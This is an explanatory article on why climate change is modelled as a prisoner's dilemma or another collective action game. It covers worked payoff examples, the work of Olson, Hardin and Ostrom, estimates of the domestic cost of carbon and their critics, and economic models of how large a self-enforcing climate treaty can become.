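# Prisoner's dilemmas and collective action on climate change and other long-term global problems

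## What are a prisoner's dilemma and a collective action problem?

In a collective action problem, every member of a group would be better off if all of them did something than if none of them did, but their separate interests give them reasons not to do it. Overfishing is a familiar example. Many economists and philosophers see climate change as another, because each country pays for its own cuts in greenhouse gases but shares the benefit with the whole world, and so has a reason to leave the cutting to others. The costs and benefits of climate change also extend over centuries, so many of the people who would gain from a cut are not yet born.

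Researchers analyse such situations using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do worse when nobody cooperates than when everybody does.

### Two players

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on strategy at the RAND Corporation, tested a prisoner's dilemma on two colleagues in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor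 can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

The same structure appears when two countries decide whether to cut emissions. Suppose a cut costs the country that makes it 5 units and gives each country a benefit of 4 units. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

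| | B cuts | B does not cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cuts | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| A does not cut | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 3 by cutting too and 4 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. Not cutting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other country does, and the same reasoning holds for B. So neither country cuts, and both get 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither country can gain by changing only its own choice. Both would be better off if they both cut and got 3 each, but then either could get 4 by not cutting.

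The exact payoffs do not matter as long as each player prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to cooperating alone. Neither player has to guess the other's plans, since a player with a dominant strategy needs to know only its own payoffs. Talking does not help by itself, because a promise to cut emissions does not change the payoffs. The players need not be selfish, since the payoffs can represent any goals, including generous ones, provided the two players' goals differ.

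### Ten countries

*A Theory of International Cooperation*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1997), uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma for any number of countries. If *z* countries cut emissions, each country that does not cut receives *bz*, and each country that does receives *dz* − *c*. Here *b* is the benefit of each cut to a country that does not cut, *d* is the benefit to a country that does, and *c* is the cost of a country's own cut. For example, if there are ten countries, *b* and *d* are both 1, and *c* is 5, each cut costs the country that makes it 5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1.

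| Other countries that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

In every row, a country does better by 4 if it does not cut, because it saves 5 and loses only the 1 it would have received from its own cut. So nobody cuts, and everyone gets 0. Yet each cut would give the world a net gain of 5, because the country making it gives up 5 and the ten countries together receive 10. If all ten cut, each country gains 5 and the world gains 50. If one country then stops cutting, its own payoff rises from 5 to 9, and the payoff of each of the other nine falls from 5 to 4.

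So nine tenths of the benefit of a cut goes to countries that did not pay for it. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person or country making the decision. The externality is harmful when a country emits and helpful when it cuts emissions. Barrett gives all his countries identical payoffs, which he admits is unrealistic. Whether real countries face similar payoffs is a separate question.

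### Public goods, free riding and coordination

A stable climate is a public good because it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to maintain it. Strictly, economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. A fishery meets only the first condition, since a fish that one boat lands is gone for the next boat, and economists call it a common-pool resource. Authors differ over which label suits the climate, mostly because some are describing the atmosphere's limited room for more carbon dioxide, which countries use up as they emit, while others are describing the stable climate that results from restraint, which is not used up when people enjoy it.

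Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three circumstances that encourage it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a member loses more by contributing than it gains, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. All three hold in the ten-country game. If no country cuts emissions, none is strictly free riding, because the incentive to free ride has prevented the shared benefit from being produced. The third circumstance is the one diplomats can hope to change. If one country's cut led five others to cut too, that country would gain 1 instead of losing 4.

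In a coordination game, by contrast, cooperating is each player's best choice if enough others cooperate. The ten-country example becomes a coordination game if mass production makes clean technology cheaper, so that the cost of a cut falls from 5 to 0.5 once at least five other countries are cutting. A country that expects five or more others to cut will then cut too, because it gains 1 from its own cut and pays only 0.5. If it expects to be alone, it would still lose 4 by cutting, so it does not. The game has two equilibria, one where every country cuts and one where none does, and which one the countries reach depends on what they expect of one another.

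Assurance that others will cooperate is enough to solve a coordination game but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a country that is certain the other nine will cut still gains 4 by holding back. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, stresses this difference because countries can settle a coordination game without an enforcer, whereas cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once requires one, and no authority above states can make them keep their agreements. (Countries do interact repeatedly, which makes retaliation possible.) Barrett adds that a treaty that punishes outsiders with trade sanctions can make joining it a coordination game, even though cutting pollution remains a prisoner's dilemma.

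### Olson, Hardin and Ostrom

In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson developed this idea into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Social scientists had commonly assumed that people with a shared interest would act to advance it. Olson argued that this assumption fails for large groups of rational, self-interested people, even when they agree completely on the goal and on how to reach it. Such groups, he argued, will act only if someone compels them or offers each member a separate reward for taking part. He added that the larger a group is, the less it will advance its common interests.

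The numbers above illustrate his reasoning. If a cut still costs 5 and has a total benefit of 10, but that benefit is divided among a hundred countries instead of ten, the country that makes the cut gets back 0.1 instead of 1. The cut is just as worthwhile for the world as before, but even less attractive to that country.

Olson thought small groups can do better, especially unequal ones. If one member is so large that its own share of the benefit exceeds the entire cost, it will provide some of the good alone. A country that gained 6 from its own cut, rather than 1, would bear the cost of 5 without waiting for anyone. The smaller members then have little reason to add anything, and Olson called this a tendency for the small to exploit the great. Small groups still usually provide less than would be best for them jointly, because each member stops contributing when its own gain from a little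 more no longer covers the cost. Olson did not say how small a group must be. Barrett's formal work suggests that the limit depends on the problem, with three countries already too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems and two hundred few enough on others.

Three years after Olson's book, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) published *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which gave the problem its most famous example, taken from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Herdsmen share a pasture that is open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in damage from extra grazing, because all the herdsmen share it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Pollution is the same problem in reverse, because people put something harmful into the commons instead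 of taking something useful out. A factory owner's share of the harm from his waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it up. Hardin thought that private property could protect a pasture but that nobody can readily fence air or water, so for pollution he proposed coercive laws or taxes that make it cheaper to clean up than to pollute.

Hardin's main subject in that article was population growth, and his pasture was a thought experiment, not a finding from a survey of real pastures. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) described evidence from real cases in her Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers whose records were detailed enough to compare, 11 had no organisation, but the other 33 had worked out informal rules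 about who could fish where and how much. The prediction that nobody cooperates held up fairly well where users were strangers who could not communicate, but elsewhere users often governed themselves. Ostrom objected that Hardin had treated people as trapped in a game whose rules they could not change. Herders and fishers can meet to discuss the rules, unlike the prisoners in the dilemma, whom the prosecutor deliberately keeps apart.

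Ostrom first looked for particular rules that separated success from failure, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The long-lived systems instead shared more general principles. It was clear who could use the resource and where the resource ended. The rules suited local conditions, and people contributed in proportion to what they received. Most users had a say in changing the rules. Monitors who were users themselves, or who answered to them, watched the users and the state of the resource. Penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders, and there were quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. The government recognised the users' right to make their own rules. Where the resource belonged to a larger system, smaller organisations worked within larger ones. Ostrom cited a review by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás of more than 100 later studies,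 about two thirds of which supported these principles.

That is strong evidence against the idea that a commons must end in ruin, and Hardin himself, in a later article on Econlib, limited the claim to an "unmanaged commons". The evidence is weaker for the climate. Countries can talk to each other, so they are closer to the herders than to the prisoners. But no country can shut another out of the atmosphere the way a fishing village can keep out strangers. Barrett also points out that Ostrom's local groups operated under a government. In one of her best-known cases, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, national legislation had already given the fishers' cooperative authority over such matters. In her later work, Ostrom argued that global cooperation was likely to succeed only with strong efforts at national, regional and local levels.

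### Why carbon dioxide is a hard case

One reason the people who pay for a cut in carbon dioxide, the most important greenhouse gas that people emit, are not the same as those who benefit is that the gas affects the climate worldwide wherever it is released. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, calls this a dispersion of causes and effects. A ton emitted in Poland adds as much to warming in Bangladesh as a ton emitted in Dhaka. A country therefore cannot protect its climate just by cutting its own emissions, whereas it could clean up a polluted lake within its borders by itself.

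The other fact is that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. Gardiner quotes estimates by the climate scientist David Archer that 17–33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years, and 10–15% after ten thousand. Some consequences, such as sea level rise, also take a very long time to unfold. Land and ocean have absorbed 49% of human emissions over the past decade, according to the *Global carbon budget* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the rest has accumulated in the air. The concentration is set to reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above its level before industrialisation. Because the accumulated gas warms the planet, cutting emissions slows the rise but doesn't remove what earlier emissions added.

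The delay matters to anyone who gives less weight to later benefits than to earlier ones. Economists express that weight as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff that arrives one period later. A discount rate of 3% a year corresponds to a yearly factor of about 0.97. The effect compounds, so a benefit of 10 that arrives in a hundred years counts for about 0.5 today. At that rate, a cut that costs 5 now and brings the world 10 in a century looks like a bad investment for the whole world, even without free riding.

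Distance in space and distance in time produce different problems. Gardiner notes that the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma treats each country as a single player that looks after its present and future citizens. On that assumption, all ten countries in the example want a world where everybody cuts, and their problem is stopping one another from free riding.

Suppose instead that governments care only about people now alive, and that all the benefits of a cut arrive after those people have died. If all ten countries cut, the living in each country lose 5 and gain nothing, so their payoff is −5. If nobody cuts, it is 0. The living no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, because they would rather nobody cut than everybody cut. Their descendants would gain from cuts but cannot pay them for the effort or punish them for neglecting it, and each new generation has the same incentive not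 to cut once it comes to power. Real climate policy lies between these two extremes, since some of the benefits arrive within a lifetime. Perfect enforcement would end free riding between countries, but it would not help later generations if ten governments that cared only about the living saw no reason to sign a treaty.

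## Do countries facing climate change have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether countries are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much each would gain or lose by cutting emissions, given what the others do. Fairly small changes in those amounts produce a different game. Continued emissions don't prove that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because countries in a coordination game also keep emitting if they doubt that the others will cut, and a government may misjudge its country's interests or put a domestic industry ahead of them.

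In the two-country example above, a cut costs the country that makes it 5 and is worth 4 to each country. Suppose the cost stays at 5, but the first and second cuts can differ in value. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other country's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Value to each country of the first and second cut | Both cut | Only the other cuts | Only this country cuts | Neither cuts | Game |
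| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 and 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Chicken |
| 4 and 6 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 0 | Coordination |
| 6 and 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | No conflict |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, each loses by cutting emissions whether or not the other cuts, so neither does. In chicken, a country gains by cutting only if the other does not, perhaps because the first cut already averts the worst damage. Each would like the other to act but would rather cut alone than see nobody cut, so in equilibrium one cuts and the other free-rides. In a coordination game, a country gains by cutting only if the other also cuts, because half-measures achieve little. Either both cut or neither does. If each country gains by cutting whatever the other does, both will cut without a treaty.

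### The 25 games that might fit

*Game theory and climate diplomacy* (DeCanio and Fremstad, 2013) examines every game in which two countries each choose to cut emissions or pollute, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst. There are 576 combinations of rankings, or 144 distinct games if the order of the rows and columns is ignored. DeCanio and Fremstad kept only the 25 games in which both countries prefer joint cuts to joint pollution and each is worse off when the other pollutes.

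Eight of the 25 games involve no conflict. Three are the prisoner's dilemma and two close relatives. In the relatives, only one country is tempted to free ride, but both still end up polluting. One is the coordination game, and five belong to the chicken family. Two have no equilibrium unless the countries choose at random, because for any pair of choices, one country would rather switch.

In the remaining six games, one country cuts while the other pollutes, and even extreme caution would not lead both to cut. In four of these, one country does best by cutting and the other by polluting, regardless of each other's choices. DeCanio and Fremstad suggest that rich and poor countries might be in this position if the poor ones put economic growth above everything else. Getting both to cut would then take payments or penalties.

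Some countries fit none of the 25 games. A small oil exporter, for example, may want the rest of the world to keep burning fuel, at least in the short term, so other countries' pollution does not make it worse off.

DeCanio and Fremstad argue that which game countries face depends mostly on how dangerous climate change is. They imagine two rival great powers, each of which fears cutting emissions while the other does not. If each would most like to pollute while the other cuts, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But if pollution by either one risks a catastrophe for both, each may prefer joint cuts to any advantage over its rival, which makes it a coordination game. This argument applies only if each country is big enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, and DeCanio and Fremstad point out that in 2009 the United States produced 18% of the world's carbon dioxide from energy and China 25%.

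Caution can lead governments to cut emissions in one game and pollute in another. A very cautious government might choose the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule game theorists call maximin. With the payoffs in the table, two governments that follow this rule both cut in chicken, because cutting brings at least 1 and polluting may bring 0. They both pollute in the coordination game, because cutting may bring −1.

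Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi, in *Coordination games vs prisoner's dilemma in sustainability games*, doubt that danger changes the game so easily. They argue that if climate talks were only a coordination problem, each country could credibly promise to join, since it would not benefit from breaking the promise, and agreements would seldom fail. They are inferring payoffs from behaviour, as DeCanio and Fremstad do when they set aside the eight games without conflict because twenty years of talks had achieved little. But governments that underestimated the danger could fail to agree in any of these games.

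Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi's other objections are about the payoffs themselves and are harder to answer. The savings from polluting are immediate, but the risk of catastrophe builds up over many years of emissions, so a country may still gain by polluting in any one period. There are also far more than two countries, and few emit enough to determine whether a catastrophe happens, so the coordination argument applies much better to China than to Portugal.

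### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett argues in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013) that whether the prospect of catastrophe changes the game depends on countries knowing where the danger begins. In the earlier example of ten countries, each cut costs the country making it 5 and benefits every country by 1. Suppose that unless all ten cut, the climate crosses a threshold and every country loses 20. A country that expects the other nine to cut gets 5 if it joins them. If it holds back, it gets 9 from their cuts but loses 20, for a total of −11, so it cuts. A country that expects any other to hold back cannot prevent the catastrophe and saves 4 by not cutting. This is a coordination game, as it would be with any loss greater than 4.

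Now suppose nobody knows how many cuts are needed to prevent the catastrophe, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each cut reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 to each country. With the ordinary benefit of 1, a country gains 3 from its own cut, but the cut costs it 5. Not cutting is again its best choice whatever the others do. If all ten countries reason this way, the catastrophe is certain, although ten cuts would have prevented it. A country would cut in its own interest only if its loss from the catastrophe exceeded 40.

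Countries can still cooperate when they are slightly uncertain about the threshold. Suppose they know that it lies at seven, eight, nine or ten cuts, with equal probability. If one country drops out while all the others cut, the risk of the loss rises by 25 percentage points. On average that country would lose 5, plus the ordinary benefit of 1, which is more than it would save by not cutting, so it stays in. If the threshold could lie at any of six numbers, the added risk would be smaller and the country would drop out. In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect, because an even chance of losing 10 or 30 counts the same as a certain loss of 20. Experimenters have tested these predictions in the laboratory.

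The less favourable case is the realistic one for the climate. Scientists expect ice sheets and other parts of the climate system to have thresholds, but they can give only wide ranges for the temperatures involved. A government therefore can't tell whether its next emissions cut will be the one that keeps warming below a threshold.

### Whose interests are the country's interests?

The philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler proposed using several games, each to model a different part of the climate problem. They thought the prisoner's dilemma describes how hard it is to maintain cooperation, and the stag hunt describes how hard it is to start cooperating. The stag hunt is a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

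Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, accepted that different parts of the problem may fit different games, but objected that two games cannot both describe the same part. If a country does better by polluting while the others cut, it cannot also do better by joining them. Anyone who describes emissions as a stag hunt therefore has to show that countries prefer joint cuts to free riding.

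Gardiner doubted that Smead and Sandler had shown this. If governments mainly serve people now alive, the weak agreements they have signed may already be close to what they want most. If they gave full weight to later generations, they might find the danger so great that only strong action was rational, and there would be no conflict to resolve. The stag hunt fits only if governments' concern for the future lies between these extremes.

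He similarly objected that DeCanio and Fremstad, by requiring both countries to prefer joint cuts to joint pollution, ruled out governments that care only about people now alive. Such governments would rather both countries kept polluting and left the damage to their descendants. The estimates below assume that a country's interests include those of its future citizens, though with later losses discounted by 2% a year.

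### What a ton costs the country that emits it

The social cost of carbon is the worldwide damage, in money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A country's or region's domestic cost of carbon is its share of that damage. A country that considers only its own interest should keep cutting emissions until its marginal abatement cost, the cost of avoiding one more ton, equals its domestic cost of carbon. Up to that point, each ton avoided saves the country more than it spends. To serve the world's interest, the country should continue until its marginal abatement cost equals the social cost of carbon.

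The dilemma concerns emissions cuts that cost a country more than they benefit it but less than they benefit the world. Every cut in the original ten-country game is of this kind, but a real country can choose among cuts that range from free to very expensive. It might gain by closing an old coal plant whatever other countries do, yet face a prisoner's dilemma over making steel without coal.

Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, applied this test to the United States and the European Union. They estimated the domestic cost of carbon at $226 a ton for the United States and $216 for the EU. The conventional method, which relies on local temperatures, gave $22 and $28.

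Bilal and Känzig lowered these domestic costs to $182 and $174 because the cuts would come gradually, then compared them with estimates of American abatement costs up to 2050 from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. They found that it would pay the United States to decarbonize 86% of its economy and the EU 84%, even if no other country did anything. With damages based on local temperatures, the shares were 30% and 32%. The European results are less certain because they rely on the American abatement costs, as the economists had no comparable estimates for Europe.

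Their damage figures come from natural fluctuations in average global temperature, such as those from El Niño and the solar cycle. For each year from 1960 to 2019, they measured how far global temperature departed from the level expected from the two previous years, and tracked output per person over the following ten years. A departure of 1°C, far larger than any single one in the record, would reduce output per person in both economies by more than 10% at the worst point. They fitted a model of economic growth to this response and used it to value the damage from one extra ton. The error bands around the response are wide, and Bilal and Känzig advise some caution.

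Even if these estimates are right, much of the dilemma remains. The estimates put the social cost of carbon at $1,367 a ton worldwide, and about five sixths of that harm falls outside the United States. A purely self-interested United States would still not make the most expensive 14% of its cuts. Small economies have much less reason to act, because a country with a smaller economy has a smaller domestic cost of carbon. A country with a fiftieth of American output and the same proportional damage would have a domestic cost of about $4.50 a ton, so it would lose by spending $50 to avoid a ton that does $1,367 of harm to the world.

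### The damage estimate and its critics

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026) uses data on 173 countries to estimate that a temporary 1°C rise in global temperature reduces world output per person by 14% after six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. A permanent 1°C rise would reduce it by more than 20%, compared with 1% to 3% in earlier studies. These losses are relative to a world without warming, so people could still grow richer than they are today.

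The journal version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* puts the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a ton, with a 95% confidence interval of $399 to $2,015. The same model gives $149 if it uses local temperatures. The central estimate has changed between versions. Lazarus (2024) reported it as $1,056 in a conference discussion of an early draft.

The two methods give different estimates because earlier studies compared countries that were unusually hot in a given year with countries that were unusually cool, which cancels out anything that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig measure those shared effects. They found that global temperature predicts extreme heat, drought, wind and rain much better than a country's own temperature does, and that these events account for about half of the economic loss.

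Because there is only one global temperature record, Bilal and Känzig had no unaffected group of countries to use as a comparison. Anything else that hit the world economy in warm years could therefore distort their result. They tried to rule this out by controlling for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, think that no study of this kind can measure the damage reliably. They reran Bilal and Känzig's analysis to test its robustness. According to Curtin's summary, the results from data since 1960, which Bilal and Känzig use to estimate the social cost of carbon, are sensitive to El Niño, to how the temperature record is filtered and to the choice of long-run controls. The method also assumes that a tenth of a degree from El Niño has the same effect as a tenth of a degree from greenhouse gases.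 The two teams disagree about El Niño, because Bilal and Känzig report comparable estimates when they leave out the variation it causes. Their results from a longer record, which begins in 1860, held up better in Curtin and Burgess's tests, but that record omits many of the countries most sensitive to climate.

Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, tested such estimates against actual economic growth. They took the International Monetary Fund's five-year growth forecasts, which do not allow for changes in the weather, and subtracted the losses that each of nine published damage estimates implied for the 2010s. They then checked whether this made the forecasts more accurate. Most of the estimates improved the forecasts slightly. Bilal and Känzig's made them worse in three of the five periods, and implied large losses that did not fit the observed growth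 of countries such as Canada, Japan and Egypt.

This is the strongest evidence against the estimate, although it concerns the short term. The world warmed by only about 0.2°C over those years, and Emmerling and colleagues say their test cannot settle how losses accumulate over decades. When they looked only at the error at the end of each five-year period, they found that Bilal and Känzig's estimate improved the forecasts.

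Bilal and Känzig offer a partial answer. They argue that world output per person would now be more than 20% higher if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019, but that the effect in any one year is hidden by the economy's ordinary ups and downs. That could explain why nobody noticed such a loss, but not why including the predicted losses made most of the forecasts worse.

A much lower estimate would weaken the case for acting alone but not eliminate it. The bottom of the confidence interval for the social cost of carbon is about a third of the central figure. If the American domestic cost were lower in the same proportion, it would fall from $182 to about $60. Since Bilal and Känzig's cost curve is nearly a straight line, the United States would then still benefit from decarbonizing a little under half of its economy.

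No comparable calculation exists for most other countries. The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, notes that a single global measure leaves out regional differences, and each country's payoffs depend on those differences.

### Cheaper technology and cleaner air

Payoffs also change when emissions cuts become cheaper. If the cost of a cut in the two-country prisoner's dilemma falls from 5 to 3, a country gets 1 instead of −1 by cutting alone, and 5 instead of 3 if both cut. It still gets 4 if it free rides while the other cuts. Cutting is now the better choice whatever the other country does, even though the climate benefit has not changed.

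Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi worked out the same shift for many investors choosing between clean and dirty technology. In their model, *T* is the cost of the clean technology relative to the dirty one, *γ* is the extra return on clean investment when everyone makes it, and *β* is the damage from dirty investment.

- If *T* is below 1, investing in clean technology is best whatever others do.
- If *T* is between 1 and 1 + 2*γ*, the investors are in a coordination game.
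- If *T* is between 1 + 2*γ* and (1 + 2*γ*)/(1 − 2*β*), they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *T* is higher still, everyone is better off with the dirty technology.

With *γ* at 0.25 and *β* at 0.1, for example, investors face a prisoner's dilemma when clean technology costs between 1.5 and about 1.9 times as much as dirty technology. The damage *β* doesn't affect the lower limit, because there are many investors and each bears almost none of the harm it causes. In a single round of this model, therefore, making clean technology cheaper can end the dilemma, but a worsening climate can't.

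Dirty technologies are often no longer the cheapest choice for new power plants. Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi had expected the dilemma to persist because people adopt these technologies for their low cost. The International Renewable Energy Agency (2025) reported in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* that 91% of the large renewable projects completed in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. On average, new solar power was 41% cheaper than that alternative and onshore wind was 53% cheaper. The cost of large battery systems had fallen by 93% since 2010.

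Bilal and Känzig calculate, using cost estimates from 2021, that it would pay the United States to decarbonize 23% of its economy even if climate change did no damage, so there is no dilemma over those cuts. But the comparison between new power plants does not show that it pays to close an existing coal plant or to cover a week without wind in winter. Other cuts remain expensive, and removing carbon dioxide directly from the air costs more than $240 a ton.

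Cutting fossil fuel use also reduces soot and other local pollutants. Most of that benefit goes to people near the source, so other countries cannot free ride on it. *How Much Carbon Pricing Is in Countries' Own Interests?* (Parry, Veung and Heine, 2014) estimated what carbon price the twenty largest emitters should charge if they ignored climate change. The average was $57.50 a ton at 2010 values, mainly because burning less coal would save lives. However, a country can get some of the same health benefit by fitting its coal plants with filters, which clean the air without reducing carbon dioxide.

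## Why do voluntary treaties tend to stay small or ask for little?

Even with cheaper technology and cleaner air, some emissions cuts cost a country more than they benefit it. Countries could agree to make those cuts together, but nobody can force a government to sign. A climate treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that countries join and comply out of self-interest. Since the early 1990s, economists have modeled how many countries would join such a treaty. In the simplest models, two or three would join, however many countries exist.

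### The participation game

Economists usually model participation as a two-stage game. Each country first decides whether to join. The members, called the coalition, then choose the abatement that gives them the highest combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. The model assumes that members keep their promises, though getting them to do so is a separate problem.

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). These conditions come from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, where a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without having to limit its own sales.

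In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) calculates the size of a stable coalition of identical countries. Each unit of emissions does damage *c* to every country. Abating *x* units costs a country *bx*²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before, and *b* sets how fast the cost per unit rises. Abatement here includes only cuts beyond those a country would make for its own sake, and the cost is net of the country's own benefit.

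If *m* countries form a coalition, each unit that one member abates saves the other members a total of (*m* − 1)*c* in damage. Members abate until the last unit costs that much. After a member has abated *x*, another unit costs it *bx*, so each member abates (*m* − 1)*c*/*b*. Outsiders abate nothing. Compared with no treaty, each member gains (*m* − 1)²*c*²/(2*b*) and each outsider gains *m*(*m* − 1)*c*²/*b*. The table gives these gains for ten countries when *b* and *c* are both 1.

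| Members | Abatement by each member | Gain to a member | Gain to an outsider | Gain to a member that leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| 8 | 7 | 24.5 | 56 | 42 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | – | 72 |

In a coalition of three, members gain 2 each and outsiders gain 6. A member that left would also gain 2, because the remaining two would abate only 1 unit each, so it has no reason to leave. A fourth country would gain 4.5 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it doesn't join. In general, staying is at least as good as leaving only if (*m* − 1)²/2 is at least (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2), so *m* can be at most 3. This condition doesn't depend on *b* or *c*, so more damaging emissions or cheaper abatement would give every country more to gain without bringing in a fourth member.

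Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, explain the limit on coalition size by splitting a newcomer's decision into two steps. When a fourth country joins a coalition of three, it first raises its abatement from 0 to 2 to match the members, which costs it 2. All four then go from 2 to 3, because each member's abatement now benefits one more member. The newcomer gains 3 from the others' extra abatement and pays 2.5 for its own, a net gain of 0.5. The second step is worth 0.5 to a newcomer whatever the size of the coalition, but the cost of the first step rises as the coalition grows, from 0.5 for the third member to 32 for the tenth.

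A coalition of three raises the world's total payoff by 48, which is 12% of the 405 gain from full cooperation. With a hundred countries, a coalition of three would achieve about 0.1% of the possible gain.

### Many members, little to gain

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, compared several cost and benefit functions. No country joins under one of them, while any number can join under another, even all of them. But in that second case, when many countries share the resource, most join only if full cooperation would achieve hardly more than no cooperation.

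A simple illustration is the linear game from Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation*, in which each of ten countries makes either one cut or none. Each cut is again worth 1 to every country, but its cost varies.

| Cost of a cut | Countries that join | World's gain from the treaty | World's gain if all ten cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

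Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that is worth 1 to every country. A coalition makes its cuts only if it has enough members to make them worthwhile. If a cut costs the country making it 4.5, a coalition of five will cut and a coalition of four will not. The five stay in because if one left, the other four would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its gain of 0.5. A sixth country stays out because the five will cut without it, so it gains 5 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. All ten countries join when a cut costs 9.5, but then there is almost nothing to gain. When a cut costs 1.5 and there is a great deal to gain, only two join.

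In these models, the only punishment for leaving a treaty is that the remaining members abate less. The threat is credible because abating less is then in their own interest, but for the same reason the punishment is usually small. Barrett explains in the FAO report that when many countries share a problem, each is responsible for only a small part of it, so one departure hardly changes what is best for the rest. In the linear game, one departure stops all the cuts only because the cuts were already barely worthwhile for the coalition.

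A long list of signatories is weak evidence of success. Almost every country signed the 1992 convention on biological diversity. Barrett noted that this could mean the convention achieves nearly full cooperation, or that it merely writes down what countries would have done anyway. Negotiators can attract more members by demanding less of them. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that coalitions grow when each member may give the others' interests less weight than its own.

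### What the others do when one country leaves

The limit of three depends on how a country expects the others to react if it leaves. In the basic game, the remaining members stay together and abate somewhat less. The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed instead that the whole treaty would collapse. Leaving the coalition of ten would then cut a country's gain from 40.5 to 0, so all ten would stay. But the threat of collapse is hard to believe, because the other nine would still gain 32 each by carrying on without the country that left.

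Farsighted countries expect something in between, because they consider which coalition will remain after everyone who wants to leave has left. Harstad considers the case where countries can leave but not return. A coalition of three is stable, as before, but a coalition of four is not. A member of a coalition of five therefore expects that if it leaves, one of the remaining four will leave too. It would then get 6 as an outsider to a coalition of three, compared with 8 if it stayed, so a coalition of five is stable. A coalition of eight is also stable, because if one member left, two more would follow, and the first to leave would get 20 as an outsider to a coalition of five instead of 24.5.

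Harstad gives the stable sizes as 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20, citing work by the economists Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra. Applying the same reasoning to the payoffs in the first table gives 12 and 18 instead of 13 and 20. A treaty with eight members out of ten would achieve about three quarters of the possible gain, far more than the basic game allows. Such a treaty holds only if each government is confident that its own departure would lead others to leave.

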